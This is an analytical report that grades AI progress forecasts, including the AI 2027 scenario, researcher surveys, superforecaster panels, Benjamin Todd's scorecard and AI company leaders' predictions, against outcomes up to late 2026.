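The forecasters' biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no progress, although they felt that people were talking about AI much more. A reader objected that forecasters mostly meet people who already care about AI, so the survey was more trustworthy than their impression. The predicted rise in attention may still happen, but later than forecast, since the law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent election issue in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so leaving it out of the average would have been fairer to the forecast of AI progress, and would have raised the measured pace.

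### Outside verdicts

*Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), an outside review, concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had come true about a month late. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, by August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and a GPT-5 agent scored 70% four days later. Both results were on a corrected version of the test, so the comparison is inexact.

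The reviewer was also more generous than Lifland and Kokotajlo about SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer used a score of 82% for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic got by letting the model make several attempts at each problem and having a scoring model pick the best. One commenter argued that such scores shouldn't count, and that even if they did, the score had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three, and even more slowly over the previous four months. The commenter thought the results pointed to "ai-2029 or even later".

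A month's delay is significant in a four-month forecast, because it means events moved at 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive eight months later than in the story (32 / 0.8 = 40 months). The friendly reviewer and the forecasters therefore roughly agreed about the pace and differed mainly in how they described it.

Another commenter thought the early predictions were too easy to prove much, because they covered only a few months and even a firm sceptic of *AI 2027* would probably not have been much further off. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts called the scenario "really two stories", one about ordinary progress until early 2027 and another about a sudden leap, and pointed out that being right about the first doesn't imply being right about the second.

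Easy predictions are weak evidence for the leap, because they are likely to come true whether or not it is coming. Suppose someone gives the leap a 30% chance, and thinks the predictions for 2025 had an 80% chance of coming true if it is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. Seeing them come true should raise that person's estimate only to about 33% (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49)).

Better benchmark scores have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone who thinks benchmarks mean less can expect human-level AI much later without expecting slower benchmark gains. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

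Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions are better evidence, because fewer people would have made them at the time. But when Collier asked how much more she should trust him because of them, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier story, but there is more technological change to get right.

Grading a scenario also measures its forecasters' accuracy imperfectly. A commenter on the October review explained that a scenario in which every step takes its most likely time will usually run too fast. If each of ten steps most often takes two months but takes three on average, the scenario lasts 20 months, while the average outcome takes 30. A grader would then find that events moved at 67% of the scenario's pace, even if the forecaster had judged every step perfectly.

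The forecasters' own median dates for AGI were also later than the scenario's. Assuming a constant pace, Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of 2028 implied progress at about 80% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's median of 2031 implied about 40%. A measured pace of 75% is therefore close to Kokotajlo's forecast and nearly twice as fast as Lifland's.

### The worst score and the November reversal

The second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and this prediction scored worst in February. Second Thoughts pointed out that the speedup had progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace, while the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

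In replies to the blog, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that the 17% was misleading because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025. When they made that estimate, METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project said that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had grown roughly as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

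The forecast date depends heavily on whether progress is slow or just started late. If progress ran at 17% of the story's pace, the AC would take 20 / 0.17 ≈ 118 months and arrive in early 2035. If the world is only eight or nine months behind the story, the AC arrives around September 2027. A pace multiplier handles a late start badly because it treats the delay as permanently slow progress.

Their explanation is plausible, but it shows how much freedom they have in grading themselves. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and Lifland described their figure as "more of an educated guess". They can measure revenue and benchmark scores far more accurately, but those are less closely tied to the later stages.

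Kokotajlo defended revenue as a fairly direct sign of AI's real-world capabilities. The blogger replied that AI companies' revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. Revenue has since grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was already above that in the third quarter. Valuation is a weaker measure because it depends on investors' expectations. It was at 44% of the predicted pace in February and about on schedule a few months later.

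In November, uplift moved from behind schedule to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the story. That lead depends on how one converts the figures. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumed, an overall pace of 1.7x requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). The story has a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, so on this rough calculation uplift was about on schedule in November, still a big change from the earlier score of 17%.

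Different measures now give very different estimates of how far the world has progressed through the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, November 2026 corresponds to June 2026 in the scenario, but by Lifland and colleagues' estimate of uplift it corresponds to April 2027, after the superhuman coder has arrived. Part of the ten-month difference may be because METR studied only Anthropic, while the August grading used measures from across the industry.

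## What did surveys, forecasting panels and company leaders expect, and who came closest?

A handful of people wrote the scenarios, and most of them thought AGI was near. Surveys and forecasting panels cover a much wider range of opinion, and their AGI dates are mostly later. It's too early to tell whose AGI dates are right, but enough shorter-range predictions have come due to compare the groups.

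### The groups and their dates

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that the survey wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

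A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may attract too many optimists. AI Impacts measured one bias in the opposite direction: researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than the rest but were less likely to reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament that ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks worked in teams. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Few participants specialised in AI, and only nine of those specialists gave a date for advanced AI in the results that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute.

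The same institute runs the LEAP panel and surveys it every month. LEAP has 60 superforecasters, who earned that title in geopolitical tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Their skill at forecasting elections and wars may or may not help them forecast AI progress.

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. By February 2026, its AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses, which together gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median forecast had once been 50 years away, and it later moved to November 2030.

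| Group | Date of forecast | What they dated | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Digest, online volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | The same | 2030 |
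| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | One system that passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, by four conditions | 2033 |
| LEAP, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if most of the panel agree before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The first row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The AI Digest volunteers found the survey mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and three quarters of them put the risk of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Their forecast was 17 years earlier than that of the 2023 researchers, using the same definition, so the results depend heavily on who answers.

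The superforecasters have changed their forecasts the most. In 2022 their date was 14 years later than the experts', and by 2026 it was three years earlier. The 2022 and 2026 questions differ, but the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's members twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

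### How the wording moves the answers

The researchers who gave 2047 were estimating when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group in the same survey estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and gave 2116. The two estimates have been more than sixty years apart in all three published rounds.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but differences in the questionnaire may help explain it. The occupations group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job they thought would be among the last to go. So they already had a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reached the main question. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

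AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and recommends quoting a range instead of a median. By that method, the surveyed researchers gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

A smaller change in format also had a large effect on the answers that similar people gave in the same month. Half of the respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and their answer was 17 years away, or about 2040. The other half gave the probability for set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, or about 2057.

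The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 also looks odd compared with the rest of the survey. In both years, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and those dates moved earlier by only one year on average. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' views on human-level AI much more than their views on these tasks.

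In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a follow-up survey, where the definition of AGI required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up had more respondents and did not reward accuracy, but the stricter definition probably explains most of the drop.

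LEAP's panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Their average estimate was 23%, but LEAP's first report presented this as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the mistake on his technology blog. The expected share can differ greatly from the probability. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel choose "rapid", and otherwise expects 15% to choose it. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, although this expert thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely. After criticism, the institute corrected the report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

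Similarly, LEAP's AGI date depends on the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which could take some years if the experts argue about it as much as they did about GPT-6 Astra.

### The tournament's results

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

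| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did much worse. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts gave all four together a chance of about one in 500, and the superforecasters about one in 32,000. Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, because a single mistake, expecting slow progress in AI, could produce all four misses.

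The experts' lead may also have little to do with knowing more about AI. Specialists in climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but their optimism was wrong. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect fast progress in whatever field they study, and those in AI were closer because progress there happened to be fast.

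Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked his own forecasts and other people's. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts came somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

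| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
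| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He says he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last. He also says he treated percentage points as equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

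Epoch AI changed FrontierMath after Todd made his forecast, which complicates the comparison. In June, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If many of those errors made problems unanswerable, no AI could have scored 94% on the version Todd was forecasting. But his forecast of 32% was still too low, because AI had passed 40% on the old version by the end of 2025.

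The time-horizon forecasts went out of date almost immediately. LEAP's members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd thinks his own forecast of six hours is on track, but the 70 minutes that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is a reason for doubt.

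The revenue result is well supported. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's at $10 billion. Their combined annual rate of $108 billion is well above the superforecasters' figure, with a quarter still to go. By contrast, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 looks far too high. OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled at about $50 billion by late November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

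Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. The median date that more than 1,000 researchers gave in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones was 28 years too late. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI solved a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, two months after the first. Todd had given such a success a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would even substantially help with a very hard mathematical problem by 2030. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few who predicted such a success. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

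The 2054 date also fits badly with the researchers' other answers. A year earlier, they had expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, seven years before they expected AI to solve one of these problems. The dates come from different rounds, and a machine could in theory surpass mathematicians without solving a problem that had defeated them all. Still, the respondents probably didn't have one consistent picture of how AI would develop.

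### The volunteers who did better

The 421 AI Digest volunteers, whose answers Epoch AI analysed, forecast FrontierMath results much more accurately than Todd, although they made their forecasts about half a year earlier. Most had five years' experience in AI or less.

| Measure, end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
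| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of them had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers then updated the starting scores. o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, the respondents expected far more progress in one year than most of LEAP's members later expected in a longer period, and they were about right.

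The survey gives no evidence that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better. Volunteers who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the tournament, people's short-range accuracy had almost no relation to how likely they thought various global catastrophes were by 2100.

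### Jobs and GDP

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. OpenAI and Anthropic's sales could beat every forecast without visibly changing GDP, because their combined revenue of $108 billion a year equals about a third of one percent of US output.

Forecasters deserve only modest credit for this, because assuming no change works well for anything that moves as slowly as GDP. That assumption was one of the two simple rules that beat individual forecasters in the tournament.

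The longer-range forecasts about jobs are still unresolved. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10–20%, as Wladawsky-Berger notes. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reports that US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause. Neither forecast looks safe, because the decline is worse than the experts expected but far from the level of unemployment the leaders predicted.

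### What company leaders predicted

| Who | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The first AI agents might join the workforce | 2025 | Arguable |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | Missed, but true at Anthropic a year later |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
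| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, but well behind on most signs |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the first three as misses. The site names no author and uses two AI models to check its verdicts, one of them Musk's Grok. The verdict on Musk's prediction is hardly in doubt, because the leading models still scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games five months after his deadline.

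Altman's prediction is harder to grade. Companies were already paying heavily for coding agents such as Claude Code, but employees used these agents as tools and checked their work. Altman had also said only that agents *might* join the workforce, which is almost impossible to get wrong. The Ledger's settled verdicts are either "hit" or "missed", but the *State of AI Report* also allows partial credit. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) says that five of the report's ten predictions for the past year received partial credit, two were right and three were wrong. Altman's prediction probably deserves partial credit.

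Amodei's prediction came true late, at least at his own company. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites a securities filing for the figure in its title, so reaching that level at Anthropic took up to 18 months. He didn't limit the prediction to Anthropic, however, and most programmers don't work at AI companies.

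OpenAI's research intern is the only one of these that arrived on time, and also the one over which the forecaster had the most control. OpenAI specified what the intern had to do in the same post that announced its success. Its agents later finished just under half of the delegated research tasks that were a few hours long, so it is debatable whether they can do the tasks of several days that the definition mentions.

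### Anthropic's prediction against the milestones

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research derived milestones for 2026 from Anthropic's date. They also include the length of task that AI should usually complete, for tasks picked at random from an AI company's engineering work.

| Date | Engineers' speedup | Length of task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks | Speedup disputed, task length far short |
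| September 2026 | 5x | Many months | Speedup disputed, task length far short |
| December 2026 | AI can do all the engineering | Any | No public sign of it |

He also suggested checking the task lengths by halving METR's 50% time horizon, since real work is messier than METR's tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Half of that is six hours, or most of a working day, so the March milestone was close.

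The later ones were not. Huxiu reported 12 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which again gives about six hours, but the September milestone required many months. If "many months" means at least three, or about 500 working hours, AI fell short by a factor of more than 80. That is 6.4 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. The true gap may be smaller, because METR's tests couldn't measure such long horizons reliably, but OpenAI's results on its own research tasks don't suggest that it was small.

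The speedup estimates are much less conclusive, because they range from less than 2x at OpenAI to 12x in Anthropic's Slack polls. Depending on the method, Anthropic's prediction is either ahead of schedule or more than half a year behind.

Greenblatt was also too cautious, and progress so far has fallen between the two forecasts. His 6% chance for powerful AI by early 2027 rested mainly on METR's trend, which pointed to an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached three hours in spring. He also expected research engineers to be about twice as fast by early 2027, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's *overall* progress had doubled by October implies a larger speedup.

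Greenblatt points out that events given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time, so one such miss wouldn't discredit the forecasters. If one person gave an event 50% and another gave it 6%, its not happening would only roughly halve the odds that the first person had the better view (0.5 / 0.94 = 0.53), whereas its happening would multiply those odds by about eight (0.5 / 0.06).

### Were the leaders only slightly early?

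Todd's rule of thumb is to expect something in six to 18 months when a company leader says it will happen in six. Amodei's prediction about code fits, though only at the very end of the range and only for Anthropic. OpenAI's prediction about an intern also fits. Musk's doesn't, because a year after his deadline AI was better than nearly everyone at mathematics but not at counting the mugs in a picture.

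The rule seems more favorable to the leaders than the Ledger's verdicts, but the facts behind both are mostly the same. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss if scored yes or no, but a near miss if scored by the length of the delay. The delay is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology.

Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026, so it ends too early to test the leaders' most important claims: Anthropic's date for powerful AI, Altman's expectation of AGI by January 2029 and the forecasts of mass unemployment. The claims that can already be checked are mostly about coding and research tools, which leaders can try inside their companies before anyone else sees them. That early access doesn't give them the same advantage in predicting when AI will be able to do the whole job of a lawyer or a hospital manager.

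The dates this rule implies also depend on whether the delay grows with the length of the prediction. If leaders are up to a year early regardless of length, Anthropic's powerful AI should arrive between early 2027 and early 2028. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, Anthropic's two years from March 2025 could become six, extending the range to early 2031. For Altman's four years, the latest dates would be early 2030 under the first reading and early 2037 under the second. Both readings fit the predictions that have come due, because most of those were made a year or less in advance.
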